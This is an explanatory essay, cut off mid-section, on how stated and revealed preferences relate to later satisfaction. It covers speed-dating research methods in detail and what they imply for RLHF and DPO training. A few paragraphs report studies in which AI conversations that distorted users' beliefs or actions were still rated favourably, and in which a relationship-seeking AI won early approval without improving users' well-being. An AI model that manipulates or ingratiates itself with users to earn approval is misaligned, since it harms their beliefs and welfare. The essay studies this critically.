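# Do stated preferences predict satisfaction, and what the answer means for training AI on human preferences

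## What people say, what they choose and what satisfies them

Researchers can study a person's preferences by asking what the person wants, observing what they choose, or asking later how satisfied they are. These methods often give different answers. Psychologists have measured the differences most thoroughly in romantic attraction, where people have firm views about what they want in a partner and then meet candidates. Developers of AI systems now face the same problem, because they collect many human judgements and train their models to produce what people appear to prefer.

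Suppose Maya joins a dating app. Under "looking for" she writes that she wants someone ambitious, funny and well read. That evening she swipes right on Tom, whose profile has a good photograph but doesn't mention work or books. They go on a date, she agrees to a second, and they become a couple. A year later a researcher asks her how happy she is with the relationship on a scale from 1 to 7, and she answers 5.

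Maya's list is a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want, before or apart from any particular choice. Her swipe and her yes to a second date show a *revealed preference*, which is what a person's choices or reactions to real options imply they want. The swipe and the yes could have differed, because she based one on a photograph and the other on an evening's conversation. The 5 out of 7 is *realised satisfaction*, which is how content a person is with an option after living with it.

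Ambition may not have influenced Maya's swipe but may have mattered a good deal over the following year, when rent was due. In that case, her list predicted her satisfaction better than her choice did. Or she may be content with a man who has none of the qualities she listed, which would make her choice the better predictor. Only measurement can settle which happens more often, and in speed-dating experiments the lists did worse than some people expected.

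### A choice is a forecast

Economists have long had a reason not to ask people later whether they are satisfied with what they chose. If people know what is good for them and act on it, their choices are enough to show it. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) disputed this reasoning. It separated decision utility, the weight an outcome gets in a choice, from experienced utility, which is how the outcome feels. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham used "utility" in the second sense, before economists began to infer utility from choices.

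Their example is a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities, and an observer who recorded only his choices would not learn that one of them shocks him.

People learn from memory to avoid a bad toaster, but they still have to guess how an unfamiliar option will feel. Kahneman and his co-authors call this guess predicted utility, and Maya made one when she swiped. People are rather bad at such guesses, even about small things. In two experiments that Kahneman and colleagues review, participants failed to foresee how a week of eating ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or of hearing music, would change how much they liked it. In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*,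 Kahneman and Sugden (2005) name two systematic errors: people underestimate how far they will get used to changed circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to. People may well make the second error when they look at the photograph on a dating profile.

Even after experiencing both options, people may still choose the more painful one, as an experiment with cold water showed. Each of 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly let the temperature rise to 15°C. The longer trial added half a minute of milder pain. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one, as did 65% of another group of 37. People seem to judge such an episode by averaging its worst moment and its end, with hardly any weight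 on how long it lasted. Consistent with this, 17 of the 21 participants in the first group whose pain clearly eased during the last half-minute chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11.

The result is also relevant to Maya's 5 out of 7, which is a judgement from memory too. Kahneman and colleagues studied short, passive episodes, so the averaging rule may not apply directly to a year with another person. Still, the last few weeks may well have a disproportionate effect on her rating. A researcher concerned about this could ask her at intervals during the year how she felt at that moment, though the study would cost considerably more.

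Satisfaction can serve as a check on choices, but it isn't the only thing that matters. People take on some things, such as the care of an ill parent, without expecting to enjoy them. Kahneman and colleagues limit their analysis to cases where someone has already judged experienced utility to be a relevant criterion. They also deny that people's mistakes justify overriding their choices, because freedom has value and those with the power to coerce may abuse it.

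Some such check is needed because when what people say conflicts with what they choose, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives the familiar example of people who report that relationships matter more than income, then take the better-paid job over the more fulfilling one. They may have misreported what they cared about or chosen badly.

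### How developers train AI on preferences

After its first stage of training, a language model can continue a text plausibly, but this falls short of giving answers that people want. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers instead rely on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. Preference learning means fitting a model to judgements like these so that it predicts what people prefer.

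The usual tool is a reward model, a second AI model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects rewards to choices. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the rewards are equal, A wins 50% of the time. When A's reward is higher by 1, its probability of winning is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. The probability rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

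Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choice. When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training shifts the rewards to lower the average penalty.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 give the same 73% as rewards of 101 and 100. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) concludes that a raw reward doesn't measure how good an answer is in absolute terms. A label records that one answer beat another, and both may have been useless. Similarly, if the app had made Maya pick between two profiles, her pick would not have shown whether she could be happy with either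 man.

The single number also combines many factors. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert says these include helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the labeller's psychology and culture and the layout of the screen they used.

Developers next train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To limit how far the model changes, they maximise the average reward minus β times a measure of how far its answers have drifted from the starting model's, where β is a number they choose. As Zhao sets out, the best possible model for a given reward produces each answer with a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β). If β is 1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one over the other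 by 2.7. If β is 0.5, it multiplies them by 7.4. Training can therefore turn a mild tendency among the labellers, or an error in the reward, into a strong tendency in the model.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best possible result to express the reward gap between two answers as β times the change in their log-odds since training began. Developers can then put that gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

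Neither procedure uses any measure of satisfaction. In Kahneman's terms, the comparisons reflect decision utility, which is inferred from people's choices. The trained model can serve their experienced utility, or how good the outcomes feel, only as far as those choices predict it.

### When each kind of feedback arrives

Developers also learn what people want in ways other than pairwise comparison. The common kinds of data are collected at different points, from just before a choice to when its results are known, and each has a rough counterpart in Maya's year.

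| Kind of data | When the person gives it | What the person knows by then | Maya's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Before seeing any output | Their own idea of what they want | The list on her profile |
| Pairwise label | On reading two outputs | How both outputs look | Picking one of two profiles |
| Thumbs up or down | Usually soon after reading one output | How that output looks, sometimes its first effects | The swipe, or the yes after the first date |
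| Usage | Over days or months | A growing record of results, mixed with habit | Continuing to see Tom |
| Follow-up survey | Weeks or months later | Much of how things turned out | The 5 out of 7 |

Most labels used in training are of the kinds near the top of this table, which people give before they know the outcome. Pairwise labels come from paid workers and from ordinary users, as when ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, shows someone two replies and asks which is better. A thumbs up or down carries less information than a comparison, but some training methods need only these ratings. Written instructions and past choices can also be used to steer a finished system, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares the two approaches.

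Users' ratings can depend on when they give them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations with the AI model Claude that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that among conversations users had chosen to rate, the risky ones received thumbs up at a higher rate than the baseline. The rate fell below the baseline where the text suggested that users had already acted on Claude's value judgements or sent messages it had drafted for them. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. The evidence is indirect, since few people rate their conversations and the researchers had to infer from the text what users had done. The exception matters because late feedback corrects an early mistake only if the person finds out about it.

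Repeated measurement can also reverse a first impression. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than to one that avoided it. An investigator who stopped after the first session would have recommended the relationship-seeking version, but the difference shrank from session to session, and psychosocial health did not improve.

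Follow-up surveys come closest to measuring realised satisfaction, but they are hard to carry out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, but only 439 responded to the follow-up about a year later. People who drop out may differ from those who stay, so the study applied a statistical correction. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, waited two to three weeks and kept about 95% of their 2,302 participants, but their results don't cover the months after that.

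### Forecasting what, for whom, and better than what

Predictive validity is how well a measure taken now forecasts an outcome measured later or separately. Eastwick and Finkel, psychologists who have run many of the speed-dating studies, apply this to romance by asking whether people feel more warmly about a partner the more closely that partner fits their ideals. To answer this, researchers must measure the person's ideals, the partner's traits and how the person evaluates the partner. It helps a great deal to measure the ideals first, because people's ideals drift towards the partner they already have. If the researcher had asked Maya for her list only at the end of the year, she might have described Tom's traits.

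A measure can also forecast well for a group but badly for its members. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer long ones. A single reward model will give short answers a lead of about 0.4, which reproduces the 60–40 split exactly. It would learn the same lead from 100 people who each chose the short answer 60% of the time. Training then pushes the model towards short answers for every user, including those who reliably want long ones. The labellers are often not even the people who will use the answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues more generally that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit rule for combining preferences, and that nobody should mistake the result for society's preferences.

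The baseline, which is easy to forget, is how well a stranger's list would predict Maya's happiness with Tom. Nearly everyone likes a partner who is kind, funny and attractive, a general appeal called normative desirability, so a stranger's list might predict her happiness as well as her own list does. In that case, her particular tastes have added nothing to the prediction. Eastwick and Finkel accept that this problem leaves a whole line of earlier findings inconclusive, including their own.

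A guess about what people in general prefer can predict an individual's choice surprisingly well. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to choose for people in general from the same pairs. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs.

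Trials of AI advice need a baseline for the same reason. Luettgau and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and about 76% later reported following its advice. But so did 60% of a control group who had chatted with it about their hobbies, and the two groups did not differ in lasting well-being, so the 76% alone is not strong evidence that the advice was useful. For a system that learns from one user's ratings, the equivalent test is whether those ratings predict that user's later satisfaction better than the average user's ratings would.

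## How to test whether stated preferences predict satisfaction

Maya and Tom alone can't show whether ideals predict happiness, so researchers measure many people's ideals, their partners' traits and how they evaluate those partners. They then test whether people feel more warmly about partners who match their ideals more closely. Psychologists broadly agree on this outline but not on how to measure the match. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35 published studies and found that few had reported more than one kind of analysis. Researchers who relied on weaker analyses were more likely to conclude that ideals matter.

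### Three measurements

Eastwick and colleagues then ran a survey in 43 countries that shows the procedure. Participants rated how desirable each of 35 traits would be in an ideal partner, from 1 to 11, and how well each trait described their actual partner. Single people rated the person they most wanted to be with. Participants also rated their agreement with six statements about this person, such as that they would turn to this person first with a problem. Another statement was that the person was very much their ideal romantic partner, which comes close to asking how well the person matched their ideals and may have made ideals look a little more predictive than they are.

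The choice of outcome limits what a study can show. After a speed date, researchers usually record how much one person liked another or whether they agreed to meet again, both of which are revealed preferences. Only a study of people in relationships can test whether ideals predict how satisfied people turn out to be, though the same analyses apply to both kinds of study.

In 30 of the 35 published studies, participants rated their partners' traits themselves. This is easy to do, but if Maya is happy with Tom, she may exaggerate his ambition, and then he will seem to match her stated preferences because she is happy. Some researchers ask partners to rate themselves or use an objective measure instead. The 43-country survey recorded each partner's level of education, which a happy participant is less likely to exaggerate.

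Researchers don't always measure ideals first. In *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy Between Stated and Revealed Mate Preferences*, Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024) studied 1,145 Australian students but asked about their ideals only after their speed dates. The dates could have changed those ideals, though a three-minute date probably changes them less than a year with a partner does.

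Researchers measure Maya's ideals and Tom's traits separately and calculate the match themselves. Asking Maya directly how well Tom matches her ideals would be simpler, but Zhao and colleagues warn that her answer may largely repeat how highly she rates him.

### From the weakest test to the strongest

The simplest analysis is the ideal–trait correlation. It takes one trait, say ambition, and uses one pair of numbers from each couple:

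r = correlation, across people, between (ideal for ambition) and (partner's ambition)

A positive r means that people who want ambitious partners tend to have them. It doesn't show that they are happier as a result, because the calculation doesn't include happiness. It also doesn't show that they chose their partners for their ambition. Ambitious people may value ambition because they have it themselves, and pair off with each other because they are in demand. Someone at a competitive law firm could date a colleague picked at random and still end up with an ambitious partner. People also revise their ideals to fit the partner they have.

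The raw pattern metric brings in the outcome. For each couple, the researcher correlates the person's ideals with the partner's traits across all the traits, and then tests whether couples with higher correlations report better relationships:

r = correlation, across traits, between (Maya's ideals) and (Tom's traits)

evaluation = b₀ + b₁ × r

Before the second step, researchers usually replace r with ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which spreads out values close to 1. If b₁ is positive, people feel more warmly about partners whose strengths and weaknesses follow the pattern of their ideals. This result can mislead, as invented numbers for Maya and Tom show.

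| Trait | Maya's ideal | Average ideal | Maya minus average | Tom's rating | Average partner | Tom minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | 9 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Ambitious | 8 | 7 | +1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Well read | 5 | 4 | +1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Maya's ideals (9, 8, 5) and Tom's traits (8, 6, 3) correlate almost perfectly, at +0.99, but this reflects patterns shared across the sample and almost nothing about Maya. Nearly everyone in the sample wants humour most and cares least about reading, and most partners are funnier than they are well read. Someone with exactly average ideals (9, 7, 4) would score 1.00 with Tom, because Tom falls one point short of the average ideal on every trait. Maya would also score almost 1.00 with an average partner.

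This is the normative desirability confound, which Wood and Furr described in 2016. People tend to be happier with partners who have traits most people find desirable, and people who are already happy tend to see those traits in their partners. Either tendency will make the raw pattern metric predict satisfaction, even if individual tastes make no difference.

To correct for this, Wood and Furr subtract the sample average for each trait from both sets of ratings before correlating them, which gives the corrected pattern metric. Maya's ideals become 0, +1 and +1, and Tom's traits become +1, 0 and −1. The correlation is now −0.87. Maya cares more than most people about ambition and reading, but Tom stands out for his humour and reads less than most, so he suits the average person better than he suits her.

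Three traits are far too few for a reliable correlation, so real studies use many more. The 43-country survey used 35, and the correction cut the pattern metric's association with romantic feelings from 0.37 to 0.19. The corrected metric shows whether a person's distinctive tastes matter as a whole, but not which traits are responsible.

For that, researchers use the level metric, which takes one trait at a time:

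evaluation = b₀ + b₁ × ideal + b₂ × trait + b₃ × (ideal × trait)

The coefficient b₂ measures how much people in general like the trait, and b₁ measures whether people with high ideals are more or less content regardless of their partner. The test is whether b₃ is positive. Suppose all the variables are in standard deviations, b₂ is 0.30 and b₃ is 0.10. For a person with an average ideal for ambition, a partner who is one standard deviation more ambitious raises the evaluation by 0.30. The increase is 0.40 for a person whose ideal is one standard deviation above average, and 0.20 for a person whose ideal is one below. If b₃ were zero, the increase would be 0.30 for everyone, whatever ideal they had stated.

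At a speed-dating event, where each person rates several partners, researchers can also calculate how steeply each person's liking rises with a partner's ambition. They then check whether it rises more steeply for people who said they valued ambition.

Eastwick and colleagues consider the ideal–trait correlation and the raw pattern metric weak tests, and the corrected pattern metric and the level metric strong ones. The level metric is the most specific of the four, and researchers can use it to test a theory about a single trait, such as whether women respond more than men to a partner's earnings. Its weakness is that people don't judge partners one trait at a time.

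### How important a trait is and how much of it people want

Tidiness might be very important to Maya even if she wants only a moderate amount of it, because she would mind a great deal if her partner were either a slob or a fanatic. Zhao and colleagues found that earlier studies had often treated these two kinds of stated preference, importance and desired amount, as interchangeable. In their own study, they asked people to rate a trait's importance from "not at all" to "extremely important", and the desired amount from "well below average" to "well above average". The two ratings for the same trait correlated at between 0.55 and 0.71, so many people rated importance and desired amount rather differently.

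Importance works like a weight. The more a person cares about a trait, the more each extra point of it should raise their liking, and the level metric tests exactly this by multiplying the ideal by the trait. A desired amount works like a target that a partner can miss in either direction. The level metric suits targets badly, because for any one person its formula gives a straight line that rises or falls all the way. Someone who wants average tidiness should like a partner in the middle of the scale best, and no straight line peaks in the middle. The better measure is the gap between the ideal and the trait, ignoring its sign. (Confusingly, Zhao and colleagues call the desired amount the "preference level", although the level metric is the wrong analysis for it.)

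Asking how important a trait is works only for traits that nearly everyone likes more of, such as kindness. Someone who wants a quiet partner can't sensibly rate how important it is that a partner be outgoing, but can easily say how outgoing the partner should be.

When Zhao and colleagues deliberately used the wrong analysis for each kind of question, the effects were generally smaller. Such mismatches may explain why a few studies found no link between ideals and liking. But Zhao and colleagues counted only a few studies that made this mistake, so most of the failures to find a link need another explanation.

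### Why a single trait predicts so little

Zhao and colleagues looked for that explanation by simulating speed dates. The simulation copied the layout of their real study, with 171 sessions and two to five people of each sex in each. Every simulated dater attached an importance to each trait, rated each partner on it from 1 to 7, and was attracted according to this formula:

attraction = average over traits of [importance × (rating − 4) + noise × random error]

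Subtracting 4, the middle of the scale, makes a low rating count against a partner. Without the subtraction, a partner rated 2 on a trait would score 14 with a dater who gives that trait an importance of 7 but only 6 with one who gives it 3, so the partner would score higher with the dater who cares more about the trait. With the subtraction, the scores are −14 and −6.

With the noise at zero, these daters follow their stated preferences perfectly. Even so, the level metric's b₃ for one trait was only 0.210 when they judged partners on two traits, and 0.023 when they judged them on 25.

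A rough calculation from the simulation's settings shows why. The standard deviation is 1.5 points for importance and about 2.3 for the ratings, so their product adds about 3.5 points to one trait's contribution. This changes the attraction score by 1.8 points when averaged over two traits, and by 0.14 when averaged over 25. The spread of attraction scores shrinks much less, from a standard deviation of about 8 to about 6, partly because some daters rate everyone generously on everything. Dividing 1.8 by 8 and 0.14 by 6 gives roughly the effects the simulation produced. The same arithmetic gives a maximum of about 0.06 with nine traits, and the largest effect among the nine traits in the real speed-dating data was 0.05.

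Small effects are hard to detect. Power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect when one exists. With nine traits, power was 1.00 without noise, 0.57 at a noise level of 5, and 0.10 at 10. (For scale, a trait of importance 5 on which a partner rates 6 contributes 10 points.) At noise levels of 20 and above, power stayed close to 0.05, the test's false-alarm rate when there is no effect. The largest earlier speed-dating study to find no effect had 187 participants. It was estimated to be certain to detect an effect of perfectly followed preferences over ten traits, but its power also dropped sharply as noise rose.

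A null result from such a study doesn't prove that people ignore their ideals, because the simulation shows that the same result would be likely even if ideals mattered. People may be following their ideals across many traits at once, while the researcher examines one trait and measures the ideal with a single question. The simulation doesn't prove that they do, since nobody knows how much noise a real speed date contains. It also treats traits as independent, whereas real traits overlap, so people may be using fewer separate traits than a questionnaire lists.

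If each trait carries so little weight, though, knowing how much Maya values ambition barely helps predict how she will feel about an ambitious man, even if she is sincere. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that a study would need 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the average level-metric effect in their survey. An effect that small would be of little use to a matchmaker, although it may interest a theorist.

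### The case for distance

If single traits predict little, researchers can combine them. Zhao and colleagues found in further simulations that tests combining traits gain power as they include more traits. The corrected pattern metric is one such test, but like any correlation, it doesn't measure the size of the gap between ideals and traits. If Tom scored two points lower on every trait, his correlation with Maya's ideals would stay the same.

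Euclidean distance does reflect the gap. It treats Maya's ideals and Tom's traits as two points in a space with one dimension for each trait, and measures the straight line between them:

distance = √[sum over traits of (ideal − trait)²]

Maya and Tom differ by 1, 2 and 2 points, so the distance is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. If Tom scored two points lower on all three, the distance would be 6.4.

In *Euclidean distances discriminatively predict short-term and long-term attraction to potential mates*, the evolutionary psychologists Conroy-Beam and Buss (2017) argue that people's minds combine preferences in roughly this way. Their main objection to adding up weighted traits is that a great strength can then make up for a terrible fault. Take someone whose ideal is 7 out of 7 for both kindness and intelligence. One candidate scores 7 for intelligence and 1 for kindness, and another scores 4 for both.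 With equal weights, each candidate totals 8 points. Their distances from the ideal are 6 and 4.2, so the second candidate is the better match.

Distance also makes a strength count for less in someone with a serious fault. If a candidate is perfectly kind, raising their intelligence from 4 to 7 cuts the distance from 3 to 0. If they are cruel, the same improvement cuts it only from 6.7 to 6. A weighted sum could imitate this with extra terms for every combination of traits, but there would quickly be too many to manage.

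Conroy-Beam and Buss tested the idea in two studies, with 522 and 411 participants. Participants described their ideal partner on 23 traits, then rated their attraction to profiles of invented people, which gave a score for every trait. In the first study, they saw nine profiles. The researchers compared distance with five other ways of predicting attraction, including a regression that multiplied ideals by traits, the raw correlation between the ideal and the profile, and a total of each profile's good qualities that didn't use the participant's ideals. Distance predicted attraction best in both studies.

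It predicted attraction better than the simple total did, which suggests that people weren't just responding to how many good qualities a profile had. But the researchers built the profiles by adding random changes to the average person's ideals, with small changes for attractive profiles and large ones for unattractive profiles. Distance from those average ideals also predicted attraction, but it was not one of the five rival measures, so the comparison doesn't show how much a participant's own ideals add to what a stranger's ideals would predict. Participants also saw all 23 scores, which people don't have on a date.

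Other support comes from simulations and from existing couples. *How Are Mate Preferences Linked with Actual Mate Selection?* (Conroy-Beam and Buss, 2016) compared seven ways of combining preferences in a simulation of evolving mate choice, and simulated people who used distance chose better mates than their competitors did. *What is a Mate Preference?* (Conroy-Beam, Walter and Duarte, 2022) tested which rules best reproduce the pairings of real couples, and again favoured ideal trait values and distance. Like the ideal–trait correlation, evidence from pairings shows who is with whom, not how happy they are. Zhao and colleagues also cite a conflicting result, a 2020 experiment by Brandner and colleagues in which a weighted sum predicted choices between invented partners better than distance did.

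The most serious objection is that distance has the normative desirability confound. The stranger with average ideals is only 1.7 points from Tom, closer than Maya is. Eastwick and colleagues therefore class distance as a weak test, and in their survey it predicted romantic feelings about as well as the uncorrected correlation did. The subtraction is also hard to interpret on their scales, because a trait's desirability and how well it describes someone are different quantities.

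Subtracting the sample averages fixes the pattern metric but doesn't obviously help the distance metric. Zhao and colleagues point out that a person who wants a certain amount of a trait doesn't know the sample averages, so there is no reason why attraction should peak when the adjusted numbers match. A defender of the distance metric could add that Maya's wish for a funny partner is still hers even if everyone shares it. That is a fair reply if the question is whether people like what they say they like, but it fails if the question is whether Maya's own list predicts her happiness better than anyone else's would.

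### Pairing ideals with the wrong traits

Zhao and colleagues found a related problem by accident. They had devised a whole-profile measure called trait appeal, the average of importance × (rating − 4), which is the same formula they used for their simulated daters. Trait appeal predicted attraction well in their real speed-dating data, and it still did after they replaced everyone's stated preferences with random numbers.

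They then ran a permutation test on the 561 daters with complete data. They shuffled the preferences across the nine traits, so that a person's ideal for ambition might be paired with their partner's rating for humour. They applied the same shuffle to everybody, recalculated the measure, and tested whether it still predicted attraction. They did this 50,000 times for each measure. If matching each ideal to its own trait matters, the true pairing should predict attraction better than nearly all the shuffled ones.

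Every one of the 50,000 shuffles produced a significant association between distance and attraction, and 24% produced one at least as strong as the true pairing. Trait appeal was also significantly associated with attraction in every shuffle, and about half the shuffles produced an association at least as strong as the real data. For the raw pattern metric with desired amounts, 31% did. Wrongly matched ideals gave much the same result as people's own, so these associations don't show that people are attracted to partners who match their ideals.

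The likely reason is that the distance between ideals and partner ratings depended mostly on the ratings. Most people want a lot of every desirable trait, so stated ideals bunch near the top of the scale, while ratings of actual partners vary widely. If everyone's ideals are 6 or 7, a partner who scores 6 on every trait is close to everyone's ideals, and one who scores 3 is far from them. Distance then mostly measures how good the partner is, regardless of the order of the ideals.

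The same bunching limits what the permutation test can rule out. If Maya wanted 6 out of 7 on every trait, shuffling her ideals would change nothing, even if she judged men by their distance from that list. The test shows that a significant result for distance is poor evidence of matching, but it doesn't show that no matching took place. Because the test only shuffles ratings within each person's own list, swapping whole lists between people would test more directly whether Maya's ideals suit her better than a stranger's.

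The corrected pattern metric passed the shuffle test. Only 0.2% of shuffles did as well as the true pairing with desired amounts, and fewer than 0.1% with importance ratings. But when the researchers added all nine ideals and all nine partner ratings as separate predictors, the metric no longer predicted attraction. They concluded that subtracting averages doesn't fully remove the confound.

That conclusion may be too strong. The evidence for it is a non-significant result from 561 people on three-minute dates, and the paper's simulations show how easily a study of this kind can miss a real effect. In the much larger 43-country survey, the corrected association shrank from 0.19 to 0.11 when Eastwick and colleagues allowed for how well each person's ideals matched the typical partner profile, but did not disappear. That adjustment differs from controlling for every trait, so the two results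 don't contradict each other. Together they make it likely that the corrected metric overstates the role of personal taste when researchers use it alone.

Another remedy keeps the distance measure and adds the positivity of the partner's profile as a second predictor. *Similarity and Positivity of Personality Profiles Consistently Predict Relationship Satisfaction in Dyads* applies this approach to a related question, whether couples with similar personalities are happier. The coefficient for distance then measures what similarity adds after controlling for how likeable the partner is.

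A more thorough method, response surface analysis, avoids a ready-made matching score altogether. For a single trait, it estimates

evaluation = b₀ + b₁ × ideal + b₂ × trait + b₃ × ideal² + b₄ × (ideal × trait) + b₅ × trait²

Using squared distance as the only predictor is a special case of this formula. Because (ideal − trait)² equals ideal² − 2 × ideal × trait + trait², it assumes that b₁ and b₂ are zero, b₃ and b₅ are equal, and b₄ is −2 times b₃. Response surface analysis lets researchers test those assumptions against the data. But it requires five coefficients for every trait, or 175 for a questionnaire with 35 traits, and Zhao and colleagues note that researchers often misunderstand how to use the method and interpret its results.

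## What happens on speed dates and blind dates

The level metric compares how strongly different people react to the same trait, so it works best when each person meets several partners. Speed-dating makes this possible in one evening. At a typical event, there are about a dozen men and a dozen women, and each man talks to each woman for three or four minutes. After every date, both people write down what they thought of each other. Later, they privately tell the organisers whom they would like to see again, and the organisers put two people in touch if both said yes.

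Speed dating suits the question because researchers can record people's ideals before measuring their reactions. If Maya describes her ideal partner a week before the event, she can't adjust her answer to fit men she hasn't met. She then meets a dozen men, so researchers can see which traits raise her interest. Those men also meet all the other women, so researchers can tell whether Maya likes Tom more than the others do or whether everyone likes him. Her choices also have consequences, since saying yes to a man may lead to a real date.

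However, speed-dating studies measure attraction, not satisfaction. Maya's list might fail to predict whom she likes on the night but still predict how happy she is years later, or the reverse.

### The early results

Eastwick and Finkel's *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008) reviews the first studies of this kind. In surveys, men consistently say they care more than women about a partner's looks, and women say they care more about a partner's earning prospects. Fisman and colleagues (2006) ran speed dates for graduate students and confirmed only the first difference. Men were more likely than women to say yes to people they found attractive, but women were no more likely than men to say yes to people who seemed ambitious or came from wealthy towns. Kurzban and Weeden (2005) studied commercial speed-dating events where the average age was 32 and found that a high income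 made neither sex significantly more popular.

Iyengar and colleagues (2005) tested whether individual speed daters followed their own stated preferences, which comparing men with women can't show. The correlations between stated preferences and yes-or-no decisions ranged from 0.00 to 0.17, so a preference accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in decisions. Todd and colleagues (2007) studied 46 adults at a speed-dating event and also found that what people had said they wanted did not predict whom they chose.

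Eastwick and Finkel then ran a more thorough test with 163 students at Northwestern University in Illinois. Six to 13 days before their speed-dating event, the students rated how important certain qualities were in an ideal partner, on a scale from 1 to 9. The qualities fell into three groups: physical attractiveness, earning prospects and being personable, which included being friendly, dependable and fun. Each student had 9 to 13 four-minute dates. After each date, they rated the partner on the same qualities and recorded how much they desired the partner and how much chemistry they had felt. Over the following month, most of them filled in up to ten questionnaires about their matches and anyone else who interested them.

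The students' stated preferences showed the usual sex differences. Men rated looks about half a standard deviation more important than women did, and women rated earning prospects about a third of a standard deviation more important than men did. Neither difference appeared in their reactions to the people they met. A partner's attractiveness correlated with romantic interest at 0.43 for men and 0.46 for women, and the correlations for earning prospects were 0.19 and 0.16. Men and women also responded alike to the 143 people they had met elsewhere and had typically known for about six months, so the result isn't limited to four-minute dates.

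To test individual students' stated preferences, Eastwick and Finkel calculated how much each student's interest rose with each quality, then correlated these slopes with how important the students had said that quality was. Of the 72 correlations, two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results in 72 independent tests.

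The students had also predicted how much each quality would matter when they decided whom to say yes to at the event. Those predictions did no better than their descriptions of an ideal partner, so the result doesn't seem to arise just because such descriptions may not be meant for a four-minute date. Fear of rejection doesn't seem to explain it either, since students liked partners more the more attractive, promising or personable they found them, even when the partner surpassed them.

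The students' ratings of how important earning prospects were in an ideal partner correlated at 0.53 with their ratings a month later, so they weren't answering at random. But a study of 163 people has only about a 73% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, and about a 25% chance of detecting one of 0.1. Slopes calculated from a dozen dates are also imprecise, which pulls the correlations towards zero. The study is good evidence against a strong link between stated preferences and attraction, but it can't rule out a weak one.

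Weak links for individual traits could still add up to a strong link across a whole list of traits. Zhao and colleagues note that Eastwick and others later applied the raw pattern metric, which compares whole profiles, to the same speed dates. The metric did not predict romantic interest either, even though it tends to exaggerate the importance of matching.

### A stranger's list

Sparks and colleagues (2020) tested whether people's own lists of valued traits predict how they feel about a date better than a stranger's list does. Their 138 participants went on blind dates of about an hour. The researchers paired each participant with another of the same sex, and asked each to rate their own date on the traits that they and their counterpart valued most.

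Suppose Maya most values ambition, humour and a love of books in a partner, and the researchers compare her list with that of a stranger, Priya, who most values kindness, good looks and patience. After her date, Maya rates the man on all six traits. If her own tastes guide her, her interest in him should depend more on the traits from her list than on those from Priya's. Zhao and colleagues report that participants' interest was no more closely linked to traits from their own lists than to traits from a stranger's.

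The traits could still matter, since most people like a kind or funny partner whether or not they listed those traits. These dates lasted about fifteen times as long as the Northwestern ones, so the shortness of speed dates is probably not the main reason ideals predict so little. With 138 people, though, the study could easily have missed a small advantage for a person's own list.

### The range of partners on offer

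Li and colleagues (2013) suspected that earlier studies had offered daters too little variety. The researchers therefore chose the partners, so that each participant met two people low on a trait and two in the middle. In this setting, stated preferences did predict attraction, for both social status (142 participants) and physical attractiveness (93 participants).

Suppose Maya's liking for a man rises by 0.5 points with each extra point of social status, and Priya's by 0.3. If every man at an event scores 6 or 7 for status, Maya will like the highest-status men 0.5 points more than the lowest, and Priya will like them 0.3 points more. That 0.2-point difference between the women is hard to detect because many other things affect a date. If the men range from 2 to 7, the figures become 2.5 and 1.5, a difference of 1 point.

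The precision of each woman's slope also depends on the range:

standard error of the slope ≈ unexplained spread in liking / (spread of the trait × √number of dates)

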